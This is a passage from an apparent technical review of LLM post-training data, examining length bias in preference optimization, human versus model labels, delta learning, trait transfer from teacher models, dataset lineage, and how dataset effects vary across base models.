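In their balancing experiment, they dropped preference pairs until the longer response won as often as the shorter one at every length difference. On Stack, retraining on the balanced data shortened the model's answers from 257 to 148 tokens, below even the SFT model's 203, and the judges preferred them to the ordinary RLHF model's answers 57 percent of the time. The imbalance in that dataset therefore seems to have caused the lengthening. On RLCD, balancing barely weakened the link between reward and length, and answers still grew. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was only 52.6 percent accurate, hardly better than guessing.

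The reward models' confidence during training may explain why balancing isn't always enough. On most pairs, the models never strongly favored either response. When they did, they usually favored the longer one, including in most of their confident mistakes. A small set of easy pairs can therefore teach a reward model to rely on length.

DPO has no separate reward model, but Park and colleagues found the same problem with it. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. Chosen responses were slightly longer than rejected ones in both datasets, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in HH-RLHF and 37.9 versus 35.2 in TL;DR. The trained models' answers were about twice as long as the responses in the data. On HH-RLHF, most of the increase happened within the first tenth of a pass over the data.

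A 5 percent length gap in the data thus preceded a doubling of output length. Park and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation. On the training pairs, the reward implied by the DPO model, $\beta h_\theta(x,y)$, had little or no correlation with length. On the model's own answers, length explained 30 to 46 percent of the reward's variance. The length gap in a dataset therefore poorly predicts how much longer the model's answers will become. With the length penalty, answers stayed much closer to the SFT model's length.

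Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, attribute more of the length bias to the objective. They argue that a longer chosen response inflates the margin, as in the worked example, and that such pairs then dominate the updates. The first claim follows from the sum over tokens. The second is less certain because DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, although a longer response also contributes more tokens to each update. Their remedy, SamPO, randomly samples the same number of tokens from both responses before summing. In the example, it would use 200 from each, so the uniform increase would cancel.

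To test the argument, they trained Tülu 2 13B on 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs whose chosen response was the shorter one. The average over five benchmarks fell from 49.7 to 40.6 with ordinary DPO but stayed at 49.7 with SamPO on the same pairs. The sum over tokens can evidently hurt benchmark scores, but this supports the claim about answer length only indirectly.

UltraFeedback as a whole provides more direct support. Lu and colleagues also drew 27,000 pairs with a longer chosen response from the dataset's roughly 61,000, so the longer response can have been chosen in at most about 56 percent of all pairs. Yet DPO on the full dataset lengthened Tülu 2 13B's answers from 262 to 372 tokens. SamPO reduced this to 339, and the penalty from Park and colleagues reduced it to 250. The dataset isn't necessarily balanced in total length, because the responses could still have differed more in length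 when the longer one was chosen.

### Length gaps in preference sources

Hu and colleagues examined 14 preference datasets and found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones. The size of the gap depends heavily on how developers built the pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared an OLMo 2 preference mixture with new sets of pairs for the same prompts. In the OLMo 2 mixture, a judge model ranked responses from many models, while in each new set, the larger of two models wrote every chosen response.

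| Chosen response | Rejected response | Chosen is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's choice among many models | Another of their responses | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 1B | 44% | −8 |

As with Olmo 3's sycophancy, the large gaps in the Qwen and Gemma pairs come from the response authors, since no labeler chose between the responses. For any yes-or-no feature of a response, such as being over 300 words long, Curci and colleagues show that guessing the chosen response from that feature alone succeeds with probability

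$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|,$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the rates at which the two authors produce the feature. If the larger model exceeds 300 words 80 percent of the time and the smaller one 30 percent, the guess is right 75 percent of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. Using many models helps, because a wordy model's response is then sometimes the rejected one.

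Datasets with human labels also vary in how much they favor long answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) measured average lengths in HH-RLHF of 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones, a gap of under 2 percent. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no discernible difference in average length in either its human or its AI rankings. In MultiPref, which has four annotators per comparison, a response at least 1.5 times as long as its partner won about 73 percent of the time, a rate calculated from the log-odds of 0.99 reported in *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026).

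A gap caused by labelers isn't necessarily a bias, since longer answers can be better. In the comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the answer built to be better was also the longer one 99.3 percent of the time. Annotators preferred it 66.9 percent of the time, which could reflect its quality or its length. *JudgmentBench* then reversed which answer was longer and had the same annotators judge again. This still doesn't isolate a preference for length, because rewriting an answer to a new length can also change its quality.

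### How much of the quality gain is length?

If judges favor long answers, a model can seem better after DPO just because it writes more. AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers, has a length-controlled score that corrects for this. The score comes from a regression fitted to the judge's choices, with the term that depends on length removed. Hu and colleagues' version, AdapAlpaca, instead matches lengths before judging. GPT-4 writes reference answers in five length bands, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and each of the model's answers is compared with a reference from the same band.

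They tested the scores on GPT-4 itself, with its ordinary answers as the reference in the first two columns.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Uncorrected win rate | Length-controlled | Length-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 49.4% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues reject the length-controlled score because it differs from human votes by up to 24 points. But those people compared answers of unequal length, so their votes include any preference for length, which the correction is meant to remove. When people compared answers of matched length, their votes were within 10 points of the length-controlled score in all three cases. Under both corrections, much of the advantage of detailed answers comes from length, though the amount differs.

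For Tülu 2, matching lengths reduced the apparent gain from DPO without eliminating it.

| Size | Gain on AlpacaEval | Gain with matched lengths | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.73 points | 3.20 points | 32% |
| 13B | 6.47 points | 5.10 points | 21% |
| 70B | 8.33 points | 6.96 points | 16% |

These percentages depend on the scale, because every Tülu 2 model also had a higher win rate against the matched references. In log-odds, which allow for the different starting points, the reductions are 47, 44 and 33 percent. Length therefore accounts for somewhere between a sixth and a half of the measured gain. Lu and colleagues' own DPO version of the 13B model gained 5.6 points on the uncorrected score and 5.0 on the length-controlled score, which suggests that length contributed less.

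DPO also raised the length-controlled score of Olmo 3 7B Instruct from 21.8 to 43.3, according to Ettinger and colleagues.

### Controlling length in recent preference data

The Qwen pairs in Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data come from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, a pairing that produced a large length gap in tests by Curci and colleagues. Ettinger and colleagues wanted Olmo 3 Instruct to answer everyday questions quickly, so they controlled length when preparing the preference data. This shortened the model's answers and lowered some benchmark scores after DPO, but led to better results after reinforcement learning. A developer who chose data by the scores after DPO would have rejected the change. Because the length control affected the mixture broadly, the result doesn't show how much any one source contributed.

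Ferrara and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the loss. They trained models on MultiPref alone, and their method, BA-DPO, gives each annotator $k$ a learned bias $\theta_k$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\{h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\}+\theta_k\{\delta_w-\delta_l\}\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 for a response at least 1.5 times as long as the other response in its pair and 0 otherwise. If an annotator tends to pick long responses, $\theta_k$ can account for those choices, and the model learns less from them. In effect, BA-DPO uses the votes to estimate a correction that Park and colleagues set by hand.

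However, the votes can't determine the average bias. If every annotator favors long answers, they may all be biased, or long answers may be better, and both explanations fit the votes equally well. Training started with all biases at zero and the model at its reference, and the bias terms then absorbed much of the shared preference.

| Tokens per answer | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
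| Before preference training | 289 | 310 |
| DPO | 385 | 378 |
| BA-DPO | 335–341 | 344–347 |
| DPO with length penalty | 311 | 317 |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 |

The starting models had already been trained with SFT on the responses that most annotators preferred, so the increases of 96 and 68 tokens go beyond what the models had learned by imitating those responses. The increases are also far larger than the noise, since the 95 percent intervals for DPO over three seeds were within 5 tokens of the average.

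BA-DPO removed about half of the increase, which suggests that the annotators' preference for much longer responses caused at least part of it. The length penalty removed 77 to 89 percent, but it overcorrected, and the model tended to favor the shorter response on held-out pairs with a large length difference. A penalty four times as strong cut the 0.5B model's answers to 138 tokens, but it apparently also increased Markdown formatting, which appeared in 70 percent of answers, up from 58 percent before preference training.

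Evidence from MultiPref on whether DPO's objective itself lengthens answers is mixed. The annotators favored Markdown almost exactly as strongly as length, yet DPO barely changed how often models used Markdown. An objective that specifically amplifies length would explain the difference. But SamPO, which removes the advantage longer answers get from having more tokens to sum, made answers longer than DPO did for the smaller model and no shorter for the larger one. On UltraFeedback, SamPO had shortened answers. The sum over tokens may therefore affect length on some datasets but not others.

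### Long demonstrations in SFT

SFT teaches length more directly, because each example response shows the model where to stop. Lu and colleagues tested a version of DPO that also trains on the chosen responses with the SFT loss. This cut the average answer from 250 tokens to 41 for Pythia on HH-RLHF, and from 372 to 308 for Tülu 2 13B on UltraFeedback. Adding the SFT loss can therefore limit how much DPO lengthens answers, if the chosen responses are short.

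Long demonstrations make models write longer answers. During Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning, its responses first became slightly shorter and then slowly grew. Ettinger and colleagues think the change was small because SFT and DPO had already taught the model to write reasoning traces of up to 32,000 tokens. They had also made some SFT demonstrations longer by replacing incomplete solutions to OpenThoughts3 math problems with new ones generated with a limit of 32,000 tokens, twice the original limit.

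OpenThoughts3 math, the largest SFT source, is an obvious possible cause of Olmo 3 Think's long reasoning. The add-one-in tests can't confirm this, because their reported results omit response lengths and every run included OpenThoughts3 data.

### Can one source be responsible?

A single preference dataset can lengthen a model's answers. MultiPref did so for two models, and UltraFeedback added 110 tokens to the answers of Tülu 2 13B. But the effect depends on the starting model. When Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO, its answers went from 421 tokens to 422. They suggest that the model's earlier preference training had already stabilized the length of its answers.

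The Stack experiment comes closest to showing what in a source makes answers longer, because balancing the pairs by length reversed the increase. But it used one dataset, an older training method and a 7B model. Balancing also had much less effect on RLCD.

These experiments each used a single source, rather than leaving one source out of a mixture. Chosen responses are longer in many preference datasets, so the sources in a mixture may be redundant, and removing any one might change little. Reducing the length gap in every source at once, as Ettinger and colleagues did, is more likely to shorten answers, but this method can't be used to identify which source had made them long.

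## Does it matter whether people or models made the data?

People rarely supply all three parts of a preference dataset (the prompts, the responses and the labels), though developers often describe the dataset as either human or synthetic. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 17 language models wrote the responses, and three to five people compared the responses to each prompt. Models also wrote the assistant's earlier turns in longer conversations.

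Human and synthetic datasets usually differ in more than whether people or models made them. Crowdworkers labeled the pairs in HH-RLHF and GPT-4 labeled those in UltraFeedback, but the two datasets also have different prompts, responses from different sets of models, and different sizes (158,530 and 60,908 pairs). AlpacaFarm, a project on simulating human feedback, offers a closer match because it has one set of human labels and one from GPT-4, though the GPT-4 set has twice as many pairs.

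### An early ranking of preference datasets

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO on 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback. They averaged the results over six benchmark categories. The table shows results for ten of the 14 datasets.

| Dataset | Labels | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
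| None (SFT only) | – | – | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, mean of several ratings | Model | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall rating | Model | 60,908 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | Model | 180,099 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
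| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | Model | 19,465 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | Human | 9,686 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

Ivison and colleagues conclude that synthetic data generally work best. The six synthetic datasets average 58.6 and the six human ones 55.9, but four datasets account for the whole difference. The synthetic average falls to 57.1 without UltraFeedback and Nectar, and the human average rises to 57.3 without the two Chatbot Arena sets.

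Chatbot Arena ranks last only because of its safety score. On the other five evaluation categories, the 2023 set averages 52.2, higher than any other human dataset and close to Nectar's 52.5. The grouping of datasets by source is also imprecise. PRM800k is classed as human data, but Ivison and colleagues formed its pairs by taking one response that reached the correct answer and one that didn't.

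They also suggest that it helps to rate each response on several qualities separately and average the ratings. HelpSteer, which is rated this way, did as well as HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth as many pairs. The two versions of UltraFeedback are a better test because they differ only in how responses were rated, but the gain there is just 0.7 points and could be noise.

### Human and model labels on the same responses

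To compare labelers fairly, an experiment has to keep the prompts and responses fixed. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this with HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries in TL;DR. They trained models with DPO on different labels for the same response pairs, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the models' answers with those of the SFT model.

| Labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
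|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with human labels on a selected 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Who labels the data can matter, but how much it matters depends on the task. For summaries, GPT-4o's labels were nearly as useful as human ones. For the open-ended conversations in HH-RLHF, human labels improved the model, but GPT-4o's didn't.

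Swapping one judge model for another seems to matter less. When Lambert and colleagues had five judge models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, the models trained on those labels had average scores ranging from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Human labels might still have given a different result, since the judges may share biases that people lack.

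A judge's benchmark score is also a poor guide to its usefulness for training. In *AIR* (2025), a specialized reward model scored 94.3 on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better response, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 84.0. Yet DPO on Llama's labels produced a model that averaged 1.4 points higher than one trained on the reward model's labels. In reinforcement learning, Ivison and colleagues found that a larger data mixture raised their 13B reward model's RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the assistant trained with it averaged 61.6, down from 62.2.

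Agreement rates can make people and models look interchangeable. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) found that people agreed with each other on 67.5 percent of comparisons and with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 66.5 percent. Human labels for 2,000 comparisons cost $720, while the model's labels for 50,000 cost about $100, so each comparison cost about 180 times as much when people labeled it.

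But equal agreement rates don't imply equally harmful errors. Suppose one response in each pair is better, and each annotator independently picks it with probability $q$. Two annotators then agree with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

An agreement rate of 67.5 percent implies that each annotator is right with probability $q$ of about 0.80. If annotators err independently, a majority of three would be right 89 percent of the time. If a judge model errs because it favors long answers, asking it three times won't help, and DPO can learn the consistent pattern in its errors. Curci and colleagues point to earlier research that found judges were influenced by length, formatting and how closely a response resembles the judge's own writing.

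### Choosing which pairs people should label

If judges are right about most pairs, human effort is best spent on the others. RLTHF tries to find them as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on these labels.
2. For each pair, the reward model's score for the rejected response is subtracted from its score for the chosen one. A large positive difference means that the label fits the general pattern, while a negative one suggests a mistake.
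3. The method reverses the labels with the most negative differences, and people label the next most doubtful pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on several copies of the human-labeled pairs, along with pairs whose labels fit the pattern well. Many doubtful pairs are left out.
5. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

A reward model trained with human labels on 6 percent of HH-RLHF agreed with human preferences on 89.6 percent of held-out pairs, compared with 74.7 percent for GPT-4o. The gain depended on repeating the human labels and leaving out doubtful pairs. In a five-round test, accuracy reached 87.7 percent with the full method, 75.8 percent with human labels but neither step, and 75.7 percent without any human labels.

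RLTHF also beat full human labeling, by 2.4 points of win rate on HH-RLHF and 2.1 on TL;DR (first table in this comparison). Xu and colleagues attribute this to removing noisy pairs. The fully human-labeled baseline wasn't cleaned this way, so the result doesn't show that replacing most human labels is itself an improvement. The win rates also come from a model judge.

After the last step of the RLTHF experiment, a reward model matched 91.8 percent of the human labels held out from HH-RLHF. But in the study by Bansal and colleagues, people agreed on only 70.1 percent of ordinary comparisons from the helpfulness part of that dataset. So the labels that represent human judgment in the RLTHF experiment are probably much more consistent than the choices of individual crowdworkers. That would make them easier to infer from a small sample, and 6 percent might not be enough with ordinary annotators.

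### Whose preferences?

Human labels can also contain knowledge that a judge model lacks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used annotators with relevant degrees for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the language for multilingual conversations. The annotators also had instructions, such as to check that code had enough comments and to penalize replies in the wrong language, so their labels didn't simply express their own taste.

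Different groups of people also want different things. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers who vote in Chatbot Arena generally prefer more toxic answers, which would explain the fall in safety. The preference for agreeable answers likewise varied among the three human datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared. Ivison and colleagues warn that relying on a single preference dataset may align a model with only a small part of the world's population. Taking a majority vote reduces random errors, but if annotators disagree because their values differ, it discards the minority's view. A judge model doesn't avoid this problem, because its training and rubric determine which answers win.

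### Who wrote the prompts

Some of the apparent effect of human voters may come from the prompts. Ivison and colleagues split UltraFeedback by the origin of its prompts and trained a model on each part. Models wrote all the responses, and GPT-4 labeled them. The model trained on real users' prompts from ShareGPT scored highest on instruction following (50.3) and lowest on safety (87.5). Training on Chatbot Arena produced the same pattern, but with a much larger drop in safety. Real users' prompts might account for a small part of that drop, and the votes or the responses for the rest.

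None of this makes prompts from people better or worse overall. The ShareGPT part averaged 57.9 across all categories, while UltraChat, whose prompts come from a model, averaged 58.6 with half as many pairs. In the OpenThoughts experiments on reasoning data, neither human-written nor model-written questions were consistently better.

The effect of model-written prompts depends on the skill they target. Lambert and colleagues built three preference datasets from persona prompts. The one for following precise instructions improved IFEval scores, but the ones for math and code didn't improve those skills. It may also help to use new prompts, since prompts that the model hadn't seen in SFT gave slightly better results than reused ones.

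### Who wrote the responses

Lambert and colleagues improved three preference datasets, HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and MultiPref, by regenerating the responses and labels. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref originally had human labels, but their improvement doesn't show that model labels are better, because newer models also wrote the responses. Replacing human labels can't be the whole explanation anyway, since UltraFeedback improved too and its original labels came from a model.

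Responses from stronger models don't necessarily help, though. Ivison and colleagues trained on three sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from the strongest, middle or weakest models in the dataset's pool. The average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. They infer that the choice of which response to mark as preferred matters more than the quality of the responses.

It may matter more whether the responses come from the model being trained. DPO makes rejected responses less likely, but if the model would never have written them, this may do little to correct its actual mistakes. On-policy data contain the model's own responses, so training can act directly on what it tends to write. Using the same prompts throughout, Lambert and colleagues found that including pairs in which Tülu 3's SFT model wrote one of the responses gave a better average score than using only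 other models' responses. Such pairs make up 7 percent of the final 8B preference mixture.

### Learning from the gap between two responses

The preference data for Olmo 3 rely on a different idea. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than what it already writes. They first tested this on Llama 3.2 3B with a feature they could count, the number of bold sections in an answer.

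| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model toward the examples, while DPO continued in the direction of the difference, far beyond anything in the data.

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. Qwen2.5 3B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen2.5 1.5B the rejected ones, for the same prompts Lambert and colleagues used. DPO on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for Tülu 3's own preference data, whose GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000. Qwen2.5 3B itself averages only 57.5. When GPT-4o relabeled the new pairs, it chose the larger model's response 80.5 percent of the time, and training on its labels gave an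 average of 62.9, no improvement over always choosing the larger model's response.

The quality of the chosen responses still mattered up to a point. Gains were smaller when these responses came from a model much weaker than Tülu 3, but once they came from a model about as strong as the one being trained, improving them further made little difference. Widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses also stopped helping beyond about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Training on pairs that ranked responses from Qwen2.5 72B above those from the 32B or 14B version made Tülu 3 worse, possibly because DPO was lowering the likelihood of responses better than Tülu 3's own.

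Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple two-class classifier. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the ideal one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of this angle for the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher. Preference training initially moves the student along $v=\hat\theta_c-\hat\theta_r$, the difference between the two teachers' directions, each scaled to length one. Whether the student improves depends on the sign of

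$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle\hat\theta_0^{\perp},v^{\perp}\rangle,$$

where $\hat\theta_0$ is the student's direction and $\perp$ marks the part of a vector at right angles to the ideal direction. The first term is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, however bad both are. The second measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors overlaps with the student's own. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so this overlap is usually small.

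The differences between real teachers aren't random, and Curci and colleagues found that this can make the method fail. They trained the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B on its original preference data and on their own versions of that data, each written by a single pair of models. The original data raised the average score over four benchmarks by 4.8 points. The single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average.

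Like length, formatting could reveal which response was chosen. On GSM8K questions, a classifier using only formatting, such as bold type and hash marks, perfectly separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones for one pair of models. DPO could therefore satisfy its objective by learning one model's style. Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, gave better results than the average single pair for three of the four models trained, but the results remained well below those with the original data.

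These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who also tested OLMo 2. In their experiment, the Qwen2.5 pair raised the 7B model's average from 50.0 to 55.0, about as much as OLMo 2's own preference data did. Curci and colleagues used a smaller OLMo model and different pairs of teachers, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. The preference data for Olmo 3's Instruct model combine both methods.

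### What else a teacher passes on

A model trained on the difference between two teachers' responses learns all of that difference, including parts that no one intended. Olmo 3 became more sycophantic this way, even though almost none of the pairs included an example of giving in to a user. OLMo 2's loss of refusals also depended partly on which models wrote the responses, and four of them contributed heavily.

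SFT can transmit traits too, even through data that seem unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A student model fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers also found it in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

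According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students can also acquire traits related to the teacher's rather than the exact trait. This complicates tracing, because a judge that reads the numbers would find nothing connecting them with cats. Comparing students of different teachers on the same prompts could still reveal the influence.

It is unclear how often subliminal learning happens in ordinary post-training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to training with LoRA adapters. If that is right, developers who train all of a model's weights have less reason to worry about it, but they would still have to consider the more obvious traits that students copy from teachers, such as refusal habits and formatting.

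### Shared ancestors

Even a single source is less clear when datasets are built from one another. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) traced 83 popular post-training datasets back to the datasets they were built from. Language models read each dataset's documentation, papers and blog posts, listed the datasets it drew on, and then repeated the search for those datasets. People checked the uncertain cases. The resulting network contains 430 datasets and 971 links.

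Math datasets have especially deep lineages. The MATH dataset directly contributes to 19 others in the network and GSM8K to 14. NuminaMath, which is part of Tülu 3's SFT mixture, derives from both and contributes to 13 more. A single math source can therefore contain problems that people wrote, variations that one model produced and solutions from another, so it can't be classed as simply human or synthetic.

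Some datasets include the same source dataset twice. Fast-Math-R1-SFT combines OpenR1-Math-220k with a larger dataset that already contains it, and 5.3 percent of its examples are redundant. In open-instruct-v1, 46.5 percent are. Redundancy exceeds 1 percent in only 17 of the 83 datasets, but Li and colleagues counted an example as redundant only if its instruction, input and output all matched another example's. They would not have counted a rewritten problem or a new solution to an old one.

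Redundancy among datasets makes leave-one-out results misleading, and a likely cause is that some datasets are derived from the same source. To measure what a set of math problems contributes, an experimenter would have to remove the set and every dataset derived from it.

Benchmark questions can spread through the same links. Caco-1.3M doesn't list the competition math benchmark Omni-Math as a source, but it contains 38 percent of the benchmark's questions, inherited from two other datasets. A leave-one-out test on Omni-Math could make Caco-1.3M appear to teach mathematics when part of its effect came from exposing the model to the test questions. Ancestry records can help researchers find such cases without comparing every example, but only if dataset creators disclose their sources.

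## Do findings about a dataset hold for other base models?

Most of the retraining experiments described so far used one or two base models. Lambert and colleagues, for example, removed sources from Tülu 3's SFT mixture only when training Llama 3.1 8B, so a developer starting from Qwen can't be sure of getting the same results. To check, the developer would have to retrain both base models without each source in turn and measure the effect.

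Final scores alone don't show whether a dataset has the same effect on different base models. After training on Tülu 3's full SFT mixture, Llama 3.1 8B scores 31.5 on MATH and Qwen2.5 7B scores 49.4, a gap more than twice the 8.0 points that the math data add to Llama's score. But Qwen may have been just as far ahead before SFT, and Lambert and colleagues didn't retrain it without the math data.

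### A thousand fine-tuned models

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison. It reports 1,059 successful fine-tuning runs, out of 1,070 attempted, on 12 base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four models are mainly English, four Chinese and four Japanese. The ten datasets, all in English, are Alpaca, LIMA and UltraChat (general instructions), two code sets, two math sets and three parts of Flan. The main results cover ten of the models, each trained on 1,000 examples from one dataset at a time and tested on 12 benchmarks.

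Some effects appeared in most models. Alpaca and UltraChat generally raised scores, the math datasets raised GSM8K and MATH scores, and Flan lowered most scores. Models from the same family responded similarly, even when other developers had since trained them on large amounts of Chinese or Japanese text. But some models gained from almost every dataset and others from hardly any.

Harada and colleagues report that about five principal components explain over 90 percent of the variance in the gains, which they present as evidence that models respond similarly. A principal component is a pattern of gains and losses across benchmarks, and each result is approximately a weighted sum of these patterns. However, the researchers stacked the models' results into one table with a column for each benchmark, so the analysis mainly shows that gains on different benchmarks are correlated. The 12 benchmarks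 include three versions of MMLU, two math tests and two coding tests, so a few components would explain most of the variance even if each model gained most from different datasets. The direct correlations between models' gains are better evidence of similarity.

The relations between datasets varied more across models than the relations between benchmarks did. For each model, Harada and colleagues calculated how closely the gains from each pair of datasets matched, and did the same for each pair of benchmarks. Benchmark scores that rose together in one model usually did so in others, but two datasets with similar effects in one model could have unrelated or opposite effects in another. This difference in consistency was statistically significant (p < 0.01), although the test compared pairs of models, and pairs that share a model aren't independent.

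Harada and colleagues describe such dataset pairs as complementary or conflicting, but similar gains from separate training don't show how two datasets interact in a mixture. Two math datasets with identical gains could be entirely redundant. Leave-one-out tests are better suited to measuring interactions, and the researchers ran them on three of the models, but they base their main conclusions on the runs that used a single dataset.

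### Why predictable data may help more

Harada and colleagues found that a dataset's perplexity under the base model predicted its benefit better than its length or its similarity to the benchmark did. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}_m=\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log\pi_m(w_t\mid w_{<t})\Big).$$

In many of the models and tasks, datasets with lower perplexity led to larger gains. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the tokens higher probabilities. For example, it is 2 if every token gets a probability of 0.5, and 5 if every token gets 0.2. Similarity between a dataset and a benchmark, measured by comparing text embeddings, had no significant correlation with the gains (0.112).

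This result is surprising because low perplexity means the SFT loss is already low before training, so the model has little left to learn from the text. One explanation is that 1,000 examples are too few to teach much mathematics or programming, and mostly teach the model to use its existing abilities when it answers a question. Training on unfamiliar text would then disturb those abilities.

If that is right, a dataset's value depends on the base model, because perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Math solutions might have lower perplexity for a model pretrained on millions of similar ones than for a model that wasn't. The origin of the responses should matter too, since models usually assign low perplexity to text in their own style. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) exchanged preference data between two vision-language models, LLaVA and Qwen. Each model improved with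 the other's data but tended to improve more with its own.

The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because three of the ten datasets are parts of Flan. Flan's answers are often terse, and if they have high perplexity, they could produce much of the pattern even if perplexity isn't the cause. A better test would compare base models trained on the same dataset to see whether those with the lowest perplexity on it beforehand gain the most. It would have to correct for differences between tokenizers, because perplexity depends on how the text is split.

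The small samples also limit how far the results apply. Harada and colleagues found no consistent advantage in accuracy from using 20,000 examples instead of 1,000, whereas Tülu 3's average score kept rising up to its full mixture of 939,344 examples. Most of the 12 benchmarks measure skills, and none measures refusals or sycophancy.

### Do the best datasets stay the best?

*OpenDataArena* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses larger datasets. It reports more than 600 training runs with over 120 SFT datasets on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B. The team compared dataset rankings on the two Qwen generations to see whether good datasets stay good when the base model changes.

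| Type of benchmark | Rank correlation, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 |
|---|---|
| All types together | 0.44 |
| Math | 0.90 |
| Science | 0.35 |
| Code | 0.28 |
| General | −0.32 |

The team attributes the negative correlation for general benchmarks to saturation, meaning that Qwen3 had already learned what common instruction data teach. A simpler explanation is the way the datasets were selected. The analysis keeps only datasets that ranked in a top 50, apparently on any of the models. A dataset that did badly on one model therefore had to do well on another to be included, which pushes the correlation down. If the rankings of 120 datasets on two models were unrelated, keeping those in either top 50 would produce a correlation of about −0.4. Also keeping those in a third model's top 50 would make it about −0.2. The general rankings may therefore be unrelated rather than reversed. The agreement on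 math is more impressive because it appears despite this selection.

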